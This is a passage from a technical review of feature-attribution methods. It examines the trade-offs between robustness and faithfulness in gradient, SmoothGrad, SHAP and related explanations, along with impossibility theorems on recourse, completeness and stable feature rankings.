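The first round improves both losses and reaches the Pareto front. Every later round moves along the front, gaining robustness and losing faithfulness. A researcher who tests only the first round would conclude that robustness and faithfulness improve together, while a researcher who starts from $(0, 4)$ would find a trade-off.

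Every later row of the table dominates the noisy starting explanation, $(-2, 6)$. Even $(2, 2)$ does, because it is no less faithful and is perfectly robust. Beating the unsmoothed explanation on both losses therefore does not show that a smoothed explanation has the right amount of smoothing.

It is tempting to conclude that smoothing is free until it reaches the front, but this is not true in general. Suppose the method reports $(2, 6)$, which is too high by 2 at both inputs. This explanation has $F = 8$ and $R = 16$, so $(0, 4)$ dominates it and it is not on the front. Yet one round of smoothing gives $(3, 5)$, where $F$ has risen to 10. To see what went wrong, let $d$ be the gap between the two scores and $m$ their average error. The faithfulness loss is then

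$$F = \frac{(4 - d)^2}{2} + 2m^2$$

Smoothing shrinks $d$ without changing $m$. It lowers $F$ until the gap falls to 4, which is the difference between the true gradients, and raises $F$ after that. Smoothing therefore does not reduce faithfulness as long as the explanation varies more between the two inputs than the model's gradient does. Even then, the smoothed explanation reaches the Pareto front only if the errors average to zero.

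The theorem of Yeh and colleagues fits this rule well. A small $C_1$ means the explanation varies much more than the model's responses, like a gap far above 4. A small $C_2$ means the errors cancel, like an average error near zero. If the explanation is already perfectly faithful at every neighbour, and the model's responses differ between neighbours, $C_1$ equals 1. The theorem's assumptions therefore exclude the case in which there is no error for smoothing to reduce.

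Tan and Tian's result is compatible with the rule too, since they show that a method may lose faithfulness, not that all smoothing reduces it. Under gradient matching, SmoothGrad starts from the exact gradient, so smoothing can only reduce faithfulness. Yeh and colleagues started from the same gradient but measured infidelity for large perturbations, where the gradient predicts poorly and smoothing can remove some of its errors. Much of the apparent conflict therefore comes from using different measures of faithfulness. The two-input example is an analogy, not a proof, because real networks have many inputs and smoothing does not affect them all equally.

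Real networks also show signs of a turning point. As Yeh and colleagues increased the smoothing radius on the digits from 0.1 to 2.0, max-sensitivity kept falling, while infidelity fell and then gradually rose. On ImageNet, the explanation they built to minimise infidelity had by far the lowest infidelity of any method they tested (0.04), but also the highest max-sensitivity (1.33). Smoothed guided backpropagation had higher infidelity (0.15) but lower max-sensitivity (0.41), so neither method dominates the other.

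Yeh and colleagues also proved that an explanation which varies far more than the model must be unfaithful at some nearby input. If the output changes that the explanation predicts differ greatly between two neighbouring inputs, but the actual changes hardly differ, the predictions must be wrong for at least one of those inputs.

The best amount of smoothing varies with the explanation method and the network. *Saliency strikes back* (2023) introduces FORGrad, which filters pixel-to-pixel variation out of the gradient. This smooths across the image instead of across noisy copies of it. FORGrad estimates a separate cut-off for each combination of method and network, and it consistently made gradient-based explanations more faithful. This would be expected if raw gradients contain erratic variation that does not help predict the model's behaviour on the faithfulness measure. If so, a fixed setting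 such as 10% noise could smooth too little for one network and too much for another.

### Faithful to the input or to its neighbourhood

A smoothed explanation can score as more or less faithful than the original, depending on the faithfulness measure. *Is your explanation stable?* (2022) introduces MeTFA (median test for feature attribution), which computes each feature's score on many noisy copies of the input and uses a statistical test on the median to produce a more stable score. On traditional faithfulness measures, MeTFA slightly reduced the faithfulness of some explanation methods, although a combined score stayed about the same. On new "robust" measures, which account for noisy versions of the input, it made all three of the image explanation methods tested significantly more faithful, even when the noise in the test differed from the noise MeTFA used. Tests on text gave the same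 result for the robust measures.

Gradient matching shows how such a reversal can happen. Suppose one judges an explanation of $x$ not by the gradient at $x$ but by the gradients at noisy copies of $x$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\bigl[\lVert \phi(x) - \nabla f(x + \varepsilon) \rVert^2\bigr]$$

The single list of scores that minimises this loss is the average gradient, which is what SmoothGrad computes with the same noise. The plain gradient's loss is higher by $\lVert \nabla f(x) - \bar\phi(x) \rVert^2$, and SmoothGrad is worse than the plain gradient by the same amount on ordinary gradient matching.

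*Is your explanation stable?* argues for the robust measures on the grounds that unsmoothed explanations may score higher on traditional measures because they overfit, just as some image classifiers are more accurate on clean images but fail on noisy ones. The comparison is fair if a user wants to know what generally drives predictions for inputs similar to the image being explained. But if the network does react to a fragile detail of that image, an explanation that includes the detail is not overfitting.

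### Making the model itself more robust

Instead of smoothing the explanation, a developer can change the model. Tan and Tian prove that the robustness of a model determines the robustness of its explanations, so a robust model has robust explanations without any change to the explanation method. In principle this doesn't reduce faithfulness, because the method still describes the model that is actually in use. But a developer who doesn't already have a robust model has to train one, and its predictions may be less accurate.

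For the gradient, the important property is curvature, the rate at which the gradient itself changes. Let $K$ be an upper limit on the model's curvature near $x$. Then

$$\text{INFD}(\nabla f) \le \frac{K^2}{4} \, \mathbb{E}\lVert I \rVert^4, \qquad S_{\max}(\nabla f) \le K r$$

Yeh and colleagues prove the second bound and a slightly looser version of the first. Both bounds fall as the curvature falls, so a model with little curvature has gradients that are both robust and faithful.

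Adversarial training is one way to make a model smoother. It trains the model on inputs deliberately altered, within a small limit, to cause mistakes. Yeh and colleagues show that the loss in adversarial training is at most the ordinary loss plus penalties for large gradients and high curvature. They take this as a sign that adversarial training produces smoother models. The inequality alone does not prove this, because it shows that smooth models do well in adversarial training but does not rule out that other models do well too.

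Their experiment on the digits is more persuasive. All eight explanation methods had lower max-sensitivity and lower infidelity on an adversarially trained network than on an ordinary one. The table shows four of the methods.

| Explanation | Max-sensitivity, ordinary → robust network | Infidelity, ordinary → robust network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 2.32 → 0.21 | 2.42 → 0.36 |
| The same, smoothed | 1.82 → 0.13 | 1.88 → 0.35 |
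| Integrated Gradients × input | 2.05 → 0.16 | 1.78 → 0.21 |
| SHAP | 0.35 → 0.23 | 1.20 → 0.14 |

Smoothing cut the gradient's infidelity by 22% on the ordinary network but by only 3% on the robust one. The smaller reduction would be expected if the robust network's gradient had little erratic variation left to remove.

The size of the improvement is uncertain, though. Infidelity depends on the scale of the model's output, so halving every output would divide infidelity by four without making the explanations any better. A network that reacts less to missing pixels can have lower infidelity for this reason alone. The max-sensitivity of 2.32 is also odd, because Yeh and colleagues say they scaled explanations to length 1, and two such explanations can differ by at most 2. The corresponding figure in their main experiment was 0.56.

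Adversarial training usually lowers a model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. A bank that uses it to get more consistent explanations might therefore make more wrong decisions, which neither loss in the table measures.

### Smooth outputs and smooth gradients

SHAP needs a weaker kind of smoothness than the gradient does. Khan and colleagues measure robustness by what they call explainer astuteness, the probability that two nearby cases get similar explanations:

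$$A_{r,\lambda} = \Pr\bigl[\, \lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x') \rVert \le \lambda \lVert x - x' \rVert \;\big|\; \lVert x - x' \rVert \le r \,\bigr]$$

Both cases come from the data, so this measure gives weight to typical inputs and not to the worst one imaginable. Khan and colleagues describe the model in the same way. Suppose that for a share of at least $1 - \alpha$ of nearby pairs, the outputs differ by no more than $L$ times the distance between the inputs. Then SHAP has an astuteness of at least $1 - \beta$ for

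$$\lambda = 2 \sqrt{d} \, L$$

where $d$ is the number of features. The reason is that a SHAP score is a weighted average of differences between two outputs, one with the feature and one without it. Moving to a nearby input changes each output by at most $L$ times the distance, and therefore each score by at most twice that. Combining $d$ scores into one distance adds the factor $\sqrt{d}$.

The share $\beta$ of exceptions can be larger than $\alpha$, because SHAP also runs the model on inputs with features removed, where the model may be less smooth than on real data. Khan and colleagues prove similar bounds for other methods that remove features, such as occlusion. Because they work with probabilities, their results cover models with any degree of smoothness. They describe Tan and Tian's results, by contrast, as sorting models into robust and non-robust ones.

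The bound is loose when there are many features. With 100 features, it allows SHAP scores to change by up to $20L$ times the distance, but for a linear model whose removed features are set to 0, the true maximum is no more than $L$ times the distance. The theorem is therefore more useful for deciding which way to change a model than for predicting how robust its explanations will be. In experiments on simulated and real data, Khan and colleagues found that making models smoother made the explanations more astute.

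A model with a smooth output can have a gradient that changes rapidly. The model $\sin(100x)/100$ has Lipschitz constant $L = 1$, and its output stays between −0.01 and 0.01, so the SHAP score of its only feature is also stable. But its gradient is $\cos(100x)$, which swings from 1 to −1 when the input moves by about 0.03. Subhash and colleagues also note that explanations can change more rapidly than the model they describe. Anyone who claims that a robust model has robust explanations therefore has to specify whether "robust" refers to the model's output or its gradient.

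Limiting $L$ also limits what a model can learn. If two loan applicants are 0.1 apart and the correct outputs for them are 0 and 1, no model with $L$ below 10 can get both exactly right. A smoother model must lose some accuracy where the outcome changes abruptly, for example at a legal age limit, but it may lose none where the outcome changes gradually.

### Training for a stable list of top features

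A small overall change in the scores can still replace several of the most important features. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2022) compares two altered versions of an image's saliency map. The version closer to the original in ordinary distance shared only 36% of the original's top 50 pixels, while the more distant one shared 92%. The paper therefore proposes R2ET, a training method that protects the top $k$ features directly.

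R2ET uses the gradient as the explanation. Let $h_{ij}$ be the gap between the scores of a top feature $i$ and a lower feature $j$. Chen and colleagues define the "thickness" of this pair as the average gap over inputs near $x$, and derive the lower bound

$$\text{thickness}_{ij} \ge h_{ij} - \frac{\epsilon}{2} \lVert H_i - H_j \rVert$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the largest change allowed in the input, and $H_i$ is the rate at which the score of feature $i$ changes as the input changes. Suppose the gap is 0.05, $\epsilon$ is 0.1 and $\lVert H_i - H_j \rVert$ is 2. The bound is −0.05, which guarantees nothing. Either reducing $\lVert H_i - H_j \rVert$ to 0.5 or widening the gap to 0.125 raises the bound to 0.025. Chen and colleagues consider low curvature insufficient on its own because even a slight change can swap the order of two features with nearly equal scores.

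The training loss rewards wide gaps and penalises curvature:

$$\text{prediction loss} \; - \; \lambda_1 \sum_{i \le k < j} h_{ij} \; + \; \lambda_2 \lVert H \rVert$$

The sum covers every pair made up of a top-$k$ feature and a lower-ranked one, and $H$ is the full matrix of these rates of change. Chen and colleagues prove that minimising this loss is equivalent to a form of adversarial training in which an opponent tries to close the gaps. R2ET is much faster because it does not search for the opponent's best move at every step. In their experiments on several types of network and data, it protected the top features better than both adversarial training and methods that only reduce curvature. They report that the models kept their accuracy.

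R2ET does, however, influence which features the model uses. In the earlier lending example, the data contain income in two identical columns. The models $2x_1 + x_2$ and $3x_1$ give every applicant the same score and have no curvature. With $k = 1$, R2ET favors the second because the gap between its gradient entries is 3 instead of 1. The gradient $(3, 0)$ is then a perfectly faithful and very stable account of the new model. But its clear ranking comes from the training method, so it is not evidence that the second column is irrelevant to lending.

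### Models that no longer rely on shortcuts

Robustness can also mean that a model keeps working when a misleading cue disappears. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) found that explanations of such models were not consistently more faithful. They pasted pictures of clothing onto photographic backgrounds and added a shortcut cue to the right answer: a coloured square in the corner, a particular kind of background or a tint over the whole image. They trained image networks with several forms of explanation-guided learning, in which a person marks the relevant part of each image, here the garment. Some versions penalised explanations that highlighted other parts of the image, and others changed the training images, for example by also showing the garment alone.

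For each version, Dembinsky and colleagues selected the model with the highest accuracy on images whose shortcuts were random. Training on the garment alone helped most, especially with coloured squares and with backgrounds that were strongly correlated with the answer. Changing the training images this way raised accuracy on the random-shortcut images by up to 4.8 percentage points on average, compared with at most 1.6 points for penalising the explanations. As expected, the gains often came with lower accuracy on images where the shortcut still worked, since using the shortcut helps a model classify those images correctly.

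They then checked the fidelity of six explanation methods, including the gradient, SmoothGrad, LIME and SHAP. Their measure replaces parts of the image with average values, in order of importance score, and tests whether the highest-scoring parts affect the output earliest and most. Fidelity rose in some settings and fell in others. One ResNet18 network was trained with backgrounds that strongly predicted the answer. Showing the garment alone made this model more accurate without the shortcut and more reliant on the garment, but fidelity fell for all six methods. Fidelity improved more often on a vision transformer, a newer type of network, particularly where it had started low.

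This finding doesn't contradict the bounds for smooth models. A network can ignore a coloured square and still have an erratic gradient, and Dembinsky and colleagues did not select their models for robustness to small input changes. But the finding does show that we can't predict how faithful a model's explanations will be just from knowing that it is called "robust".

Lower fidelity also doesn't necessarily mean a worse model. A network that relies on a coloured square in the corner of an image can have very faithful explanations, because they only have to highlight the square. When Dembinsky and colleagues combined all their training objectives on images of garments with such squares, the network relied more on the garment and its explanations highlighted the garment more, but fidelity fell. They attribute the drop to the explanations shifting further towards the garment than the network's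 behaviour did.

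## Properties that no attribution method can combine

Smoothing an explanation or retraining a model can improve a poor trade-off, but four theorems describe combinations of properties that no attribution method can achieve. Only one shows a conflict between robustness to input changes and the advice users want on how to get a better decision. The other three limit what faithful explanations, or explanations that satisfy the completeness axiom, can achieve. None of the four involves retraining, unlike the theorem of Caraker and colleagues on correlated features. One method can still dominate another even if no method has every desirable property.

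### Robust explanations cannot always give useful advice

A rejected loan applicant may want to know what to change to get a better decision. Researchers call such a change recourse. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, treat a list of scores as a direction in which to move the features. They call a method recourse sensitive if its scores always satisfy

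$$\phi(x) = \alpha (y - x) \quad \text{for some } \alpha > 0 \text{ and some } y \text{ with } \lVert y - x \rVert \le \delta \text{ and } u(x, y) \ge \tau$$

Here $y$ is the changed input, $\delta$ is how far the user can move, $u(x, y)$ is the user's gain, and $\tau$ is the smallest gain that satisfies the user. Only the direction of the scores matters, not their size. If no change within distance $\delta$ gives the user a gain of at least $\tau$, the scores can be anything.

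For robustness, Fokkema and colleagues require only that $\phi$ is continuous, meaning it has no sudden jumps. Any method with a finite Lipschitz constant is continuous, so if continuity is impossible, a finite Lipschitz constant is too.

Even the model $f(x) = x^2$ produces a conflict when a user wants to raise the output by at least 1 and can move $x$ by up to 2. Moving left by 2 changes the output by $(x - 2)^2 - x^2 = 4 - 4x$, which is at least 1 when $x \le 3/4$. By symmetry, moving right by 2 works when $x \ge -3/4$.

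| Input | Directions that work | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Below −¾ | Left | Must be negative |
| −¾ to ¾ | Left and right | Either sign, but not 0 |
| Above ¾ | Right | Must be positive |

A continuous score that is negative on the left and positive on the right must equal 0 somewhere between −¾ and ¾, and a score of 0 gives the user no advice. For example, the gradient and SmoothGrad both give $2x$ for this model, which is 0 at $x = 0$, although the user could gain by moving either way.

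The general theorem covers any $\delta > 0$ and any gain that depends only on the model's outputs before and after the change. It assumes that some change of output would satisfy the user, that the starting output does not already do so, and that the allowed inputs contain a straight segment longer than $\delta$. Under these conditions, some continuous model has no attribution method that is both continuous and recourse sensitive. But for a linear model, the gradient has both properties if the user wants a higher output and can change every feature.

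The conflict also depends on the user. If the user of $x^2$ can move by only ½, moving left works when $x \le -¾$ and moving right works when $x \ge ¾$. Nothing works in between, so the score can pass through 0 there, and the gradient is both continuous and recourse-sensitive. More generally, for models with one feature, Fokkema and colleagues prove that a continuous, recourse-sensitive method exists exactly when one can assign each input that has options to one of them ("left", "right" or "already satisfied") under two conditions. There must be at least one point between the left and right groups, and no point on the edge of the satisfied group may belong to the left or right group.

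A continuous method may fail very rarely. For $x^2$, the gradient gives correct advice at every input except 0. A discontinuous method can give valid advice everywhere, but its advice has to reverse somewhere. Fokkema and colleagues point out that even a single jump affects a whole neighbourhood of users, because each is close to someone who receives very different advice. They would give up robustness before recourse, since the purpose of such an explanation is to give advice.

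Fokkema and colleagues also show less subtle failures of existing methods. In one experiment, an automatic check accepts a profile picture if the person and the background differ enough in average brightness. For a rejected picture with no contrast, the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients gave every pixel a score of 0. One version of LIME gave every pixel the same large positive score, but brightening every pixel equally leaves the contrast unchanged. Integrated Gradients can also point the wrong way over a wide range. For $e^{-x^2}$ with baseline 0, its score is $e^{-x^2} - 1$. This correctly describes the difference in output from the baseline, but it is negative for every $x$ except 0, so its sign doesn't reliably show which way to move. A user at $x = 3$ who wants a lower output and moves in the direction of the sign would go left, which raises the output.

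### Ways to make advice continuous

An attribution method can be both continuous and recourse sensitive if the model is restricted. Fokkema and colleagues prove that pointing to the nearest input with a favourable decision has both properties when those inputs form a convex set, such as a filled circle. Someone outside the circle who wants to get in always has a single nearest point, which moves gradually as the person moves. But someone at the centre who wants to get out has equally near exits in every direction, and a small step changes which one is nearest. Fokkema and colleagues consider the convexity condition very restrictive, because most useful models are too complicated to meet it.

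*ElliCE* (2026) applies the same idea to recourse meant to remain valid when the model changes. It subtracts a safety margin from an applicant's linear score, to account for other models that perform almost equally well, and requires the result to reach a threshold. The inputs that meet this requirement form a convex set, so two applicants' nearest acceptable inputs are never further apart than their original inputs.

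Another option is to give users a set of directions instead of one. For $x^2$, the explanation would offer both "left" and "right" between −¾ and ¾. Users at −0.76 and −0.74 would then both get the advice to move left, but only the second would learn that moving right also works. The set still changes abruptly at −¾, so this approach requires a weaker notion of continuity that lets directions appear or vanish at a boundary. Fokkema and colleagues suggest set-valued explanations only as a preliminary idea.

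They also suggest explaining the decision using more abstract features. In the photograph example, "increase the contrast" is good advice for every rejected picture. This advice remains stable because it leaves users to decide whether to brighten the person or the background.

If the model's output jumps, as a decision tree's does, the conflict extends to faithfulness. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* proves that no locally faithful method can give explanations that vary continuously with the input at such a jump. None of the escapes above removes this problem, because a faithful explanation has to reflect the jump.

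### Scores that add up but do not reveal direction

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask whether someone who sees only a feature's score can tell how the model responds to that feature. Their theorem covers methods that satisfy both the completeness axiom and linearity. Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the two properties are compatible, because SHAP has both when it fills in removed features independently, and Integrated Gradients has both for sufficiently smooth models.

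The three models below have one feature. The input is 2 and the baseline is 0.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Score | Effect of raising $x$ slightly from 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 + \lvert x - 1 \rvert$ | 2 | 2 | 0 | Output rises |
| $3 - \lvert x - 1 \rvert$ | 2 | 2 | 0 | Output falls |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | None |

With only one feature, the completeness axiom fixes the score at $f(2) - f(0)$, so SHAP and Integrated Gradients both give 0 for all three models. A score of 0 therefore does not show that the feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a practical example, a study of cancer trials in which Liu and colleagues took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival.

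The general proof works the same way. It keeps the model's behaviour near the input fixed and changes its slope further away until the baseline output gives the desired score. This requires that the baseline has some probability outside that neighbourhood and that the class of possible models includes such piecewise linear functions, which neural networks of moderate size can represent. Linearity then extends the argument from one feature to many.

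Suppose a user applies some rule to the scores to decide between two behaviours, such as "rising" and "falling". Let the specificity be the lowest probability of a correct answer over all models with the first behaviour, and let the sensitivity be the same for the second. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

Tossing a coin gives ½ + ½ = 1, so no rule does better than guessing in the worst case. The theorem limits faithfulness on one kind of question and does not address stability. It applies to a whole class of models rather than any single one, so someone who knows that the model is linear can still use SHAP scores to find the direction of each effect, provided the input differs from the baseline.

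The worst case may be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied averages. For the models $ax^n - x$ with a normally distributed $a$, they state that the score and the slope at $x = 1$ have opposite signs in 25% to 50% of cases. Their proof also requires the baseline values to average to zero, which they do not state. When $n = 2$, the signs disagree in 31% of cases with baselines of 0.8 and −0.8, but in only 2% with a single baseline of 0.8, which violates this condition.

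Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They then tested whether they could use the scores to predict if raising or lowering a feature would increase the output more, and if the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. Both tests considered changes of up to 10% of the feature's range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images no method clearly beat guessing.

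### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model on enough altered inputs to answer it. Suppose a user wants to know whether changing one feature by up to $\delta$ can change the output by at least $\varepsilon$. If the output changes by at most $L$ per unit of input, an effect of that size must produce some change across at least a share $\varepsilon / (L\delta)$ of the range. With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this share is one fifth, so 11 random values of the feature will reveal the effect with a probability of at least 91%.

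The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together. For ten features and the same limits, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect an effect more than 90% of the time. Using this approach means giving up on a single list of scores that answers every question.

### Adding up to the output or staying fixed

The completeness axiom also conflicts with what *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) calls weak dependence on the input. Many neural networks are piecewise linear, meaning they divide the input space into regions and apply one linear function in each. Weak dependence, which the plain gradient satisfies, requires the scores in a region to depend only on that region's function, so all inputs in the region get the same scores.

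This conflicts with the usual completeness axiom. For $f(x) = 2x$ with baseline 0, the axiom requires a score of $2x$, which varies with the input. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore use a looser version, which requires only that one can recover the model's output, or its difference from the baseline output, from the scores and the inputs. The gradient of $2x$ satisfies this version because multiplying it by the input gives the output.

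Even the looser version is impossible in general. A linear function of $d$ features has $d$ weights and a constant, but an attribution has only $d$ scores. If the scores vary continuously with the weights and the constant, as the gradient does, different functions must share the same scores. For example, $\max(0, x - 1)$ and $\max(0, x - 2)$ both have a gradient of 1 at $x = 3$ and 0 at $x = 0$, although their outputs at 3 are 2 and 1. Without continuity, counting numbers does not prove the theorem, because one score could encode two numbers by interleaving their digits.

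Srinivas and Fleuret name two exceptions: linear models and piecewise linear networks without constants. The gradient is complete in the looser sense for both.

They illustrate the cost of choosing completeness with a model that equals $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both features are at most 1 and $3x_1 + x_2$ when both are above 1. These are the Integrated Gradients scores with baseline $(0, 0)$:

| Input | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
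|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4 |
| (4, 4) | 10 | 6 |

The same linear function applies at all three inputs, so the output is three times as sensitive to $x_1$ as to $x_2$ at each of them. Yet the ranking of the features reverses, because the line from the baseline first crosses the region where $x_2$ matters more.

Weak dependence is a different kind of stability from input robustness. It requires attributions to stay constant within a region but lets them jump by any amount between regions. The gradient of $\max(0, x)$ satisfies it despite jumping at 0. By contrast, Shapley values that replace removed features with a fixed baseline satisfy the completeness axiom and are continuous whenever the model is, because they are weighted sums of its outputs. The theorem therefore does not show that completeness and input robustness conflict.

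Srinivas and Fleuret avoid the limit by reporting more numbers. Their full-gradient representation gives scores to the network's internal constants, known as biases, as well as to its inputs. For networks built from units of the form $\max(0, x)$, these scores add up exactly to the output:

$$f(x) = \nabla_x f(x) \cdot x + \nabla_b f(x) \cdot b$$

Here $b$ is the list of biases. The earlier one-feature model $1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$ has an output of 1 and a gradient of 0 at $x = 2$. The full-gradient representation attributes all of this output to the constant in front and none to the input. This is accurate, but a large network has too many biases for a person to read, so Srinivas and Fleuret also combine the scores into a single heatmap called FullGrad. They acknowledge that this heatmap is an ordinary attribution, so it cannot have both properties.

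*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) instead drops completeness as too restrictive and keeps linearity. It defines explanations for functions that are 1 in some region and 0 elsewhere, then adds these up to explain more complicated models. Without completeness, the theorems of Bilodeau and colleagues and of Srinivas and Fleuret no longer apply. However, the new scores are not guaranteed to answer a user's question, and the plain gradient, which also lacks completeness, can mislead about the effect of larger changes to the input.

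### No explanation is best in every neighbourhood

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that eight common methods all approximate the model with a simpler one. The methods differ in the loss they minimise and in the neighbourhood, the set of altered inputs on which they compare the two models. For instance, SmoothGrad matches gradients at noisy copies of the input, while LIME and SHAP match outputs when features are missing.

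Let $\mathcal{G}$ be the class of simple models, such as all linear functions. The distance from $f$ to this class is the worst-case loss of the best simple model:

$$d(f, \mathcal{G}) = \min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \max_{x} \ell(f, g, x)$$

Han and colleagues prove that, however well an explanation fits in one neighbourhood, its largest loss in some other neighbourhood is at least $d(f, \mathcal{G})$. This is because, by definition, every simple model has a loss of at least $d(f, \mathcal{G})$ at some input, and one can choose a neighbourhood that contains this input.

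For example, we can use a straight line to explain the output of $f(x) = x^2$ at $x = ½$, with inputs between 0 and 2. The gradient gives the line $x - ¼$, which is accurate for tiny changes but too low by 2.25 at $x = 2$. The line $2x - ½$ has a maximum error of ½ over the whole range, the smallest of any line. But it is wrong by ¼ at $x = ½$, and its slope is twice that of $f$ at that point.

The bound alone does not rule out an explanation that is best in every neighbourhood, because all explanations might do badly in the same places. But some line always fits a single input exactly, and a single input counts as a neighbourhood. A line that was best in every neighbourhood would therefore have to fit exactly at every input, which is possible only if the model itself is linear. The result holds exactly when the model is outside the class of simple models. It limits faithfulness across neighbourhoods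 and does not involve stability, since the input being explained never changes.

The theorem allows the second neighbourhood to be far from the input, where a user may not care about the error. Han and colleagues found that the choice of neighbourhood also matters for realistic alterations. They explained 100 of a neural network's predictions of life expectancy, then altered the features that each method ranked lowest, which should barely affect the output. When they set these features to zero, LIME, SHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and the gradient times the input did best. When they added noise instead, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best.

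They advise choosing the neighbourhood first. The loss and the class of simple models then determine the best explanation. They also recommend checking that a method can recover a model that is simple enough to be its own explanation. Methods that set features to zero can fail this check. For example, the model $\sin(\pi x)$ outputs 0 at both $x = 1$ and $x = 0$, so changing $x$ from 1 to 0 suggests that the feature has no effect, although the slope at $x = 1$ is $-\pi$.

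### When stability makes an explanation more informative

An explanation can be faithful and stable but tell the recipient nothing new, for example if it only repeats the model's output. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures how much an explanation narrows down the models that the recipient considers possible and that agree with the known prediction. An explanation is informative if the models that also match it form a less complex class, where complexity means how well the class can fit random labels.

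By this standard, the gradient is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function. Altering a function in a tiny area around the input can give it any gradient there without changing its values at a fixed sample of other points. For example, $x + \sin(100x)/100$ never differs from $x$ by more than 0.01, but its gradient ranges from 0 to 2. A correct gradient still describes the effect of sufficiently small changes, but the recipient does not know how small. Bilodeau and colleagues state that sufficiently local questions can be answered perfectly using the gradient, but in their proof they choose the size of the neighbourhood after fixing the model.

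Restricting the class of models solves this problem. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are informative for functions with small gradients and low curvature, and that SHAP is informative for shallow decision trees but not for decision trees in general. With a limit $K$ on the curvature, the recipient can also judge how far to trust a gradient, because its prediction for a move of length $r$ is off by at most $Kr^2/2$. For a move of 0.1, the error is at most 0.0005 if $K = 0.1$, but if $K = 100$, as in the sine example, the bound is 0.5, which is too large to be useful.

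Alternatively, the developer can guarantee that an explanation holds throughout a neighbourhood. If the gradient is the same everywhere in a connected region, the recipient can use it and one output to predict every other output there. Stability then makes a faithful explanation more informative rather than competing with faithfulness. Günther and colleagues doubt that current methods without such guarantees would satisfy Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, which gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. The recipient must still trust the guarantee or check it, and Günther and colleagues cite earlier work showing that explanations are hard to audit after the fact.

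## Feature rankings that must survive retraining

Caraker and colleagues' impossibility theorem applies when a developer trains the same kind of model more than once. If two features are nearly interchangeable, no ranking of the features can agree with every retrained model, stay the same from one model to the next, and order every pair. The proof is short and sound. They also claim that averaging SHAP values over many retrained models is the best possible response, but this depends on assumptions that often fail.

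*The Attribution Impossibility* is a preprint by independent researchers, dated May 2026. The objections below come from checking its definitions, proofs and tables against one another, not from a published reply. The preprint's account of earlier work also needs care, because it credits Bilodeau and colleagues with proving that the completeness axiom and linearity cannot coexist, when their theorem is about methods that have both.

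### Collinear features and equally good models

Statisticians call features collinear when one is nearly a linear function of the others. Caraker and colleagues use the word more loosely, to mean a group of features in which every pair has the same positive correlation $\rho$. Salary and bonus might form such a group in lending data.

Collinear features matter because they allow many different models to perform almost equally well. Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, work with the set of all models in a class $\mathcal{F}$ whose loss on the data is at most $\epsilon$:

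$$\mathcal{R}(\epsilon) = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} : \hat{L}(f) \le \epsilon \}$$

This is the Rashomon set, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

Suppose the outcome is $1.2x_1 + x_2$ plus noise, and both features have mean 0 and variance 1. The best linear model gives $x_1$ the larger coefficient. A model that gives $x_2$ the larger one must have a mean squared error that is higher by more than

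$$0.02 \, (1 - \rho)$$

Reversing the order raises the error by 0.02 when the features are uncorrelated, but by only 0.0004 when their correlation is 0.98, because the two features can then stand in for each other. If a developer accepts any model within 0.001 of the lowest error, the Rashomon set contains both orders when the correlation is 0.98 but only one when the features are uncorrelated.

### The theorem and its proof

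Let $\varphi_j(f) \ge 0$ be the global importance of feature $j$ in model $f$, such as its mean absolute SHAP value. Caraker and colleagues want a ranking with three properties:

- Faithful: if $\varphi_j(f) > \varphi_k(f)$, the ranking for model $f$ puts $j$ above $k$.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model.
- Total: the ranking decides every pair of features.

They assume that for any two features in a collinear group, the first has higher importance in some model and the second has higher importance in another. They call this the Rashomon property.

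Suppose salary is ahead of bonus in model $f$ and behind it in model $f'$. A total ranking has to put one of them first, say salary. If the ranking is stable, salary also comes first in the ranking for $f'$. But a ranking faithful to $f'$ must put bonus first. The same argument works if the ranking puts bonus first, so no ranking can be total, stable and faithful at once.

With these definitions, the proof doesn't need totality. Faithfulness to $f$ requires salary above bonus, and faithfulness to $f'$ requires the reverse, so a single fixed ranking cannot be faithful to both models even if it may leave other pairs undecided. Totality matters only if "faithful" means something weaker, namely that the ranking never reverses a model's order but may report a tie. With that weaker meaning, each pair of properties is possible:

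| Properties kept | Property given up | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful and total | Stable | Rank the features separately for each model |
| Stable and total | Faithful | Always put salary above bonus |
| Faithful (weaker meaning) and stable | Total | Report salary and bonus as tied |

Caraker and colleagues in effect adopt the weaker meaning later, when they measure unfaithfulness and count a tie as no error.

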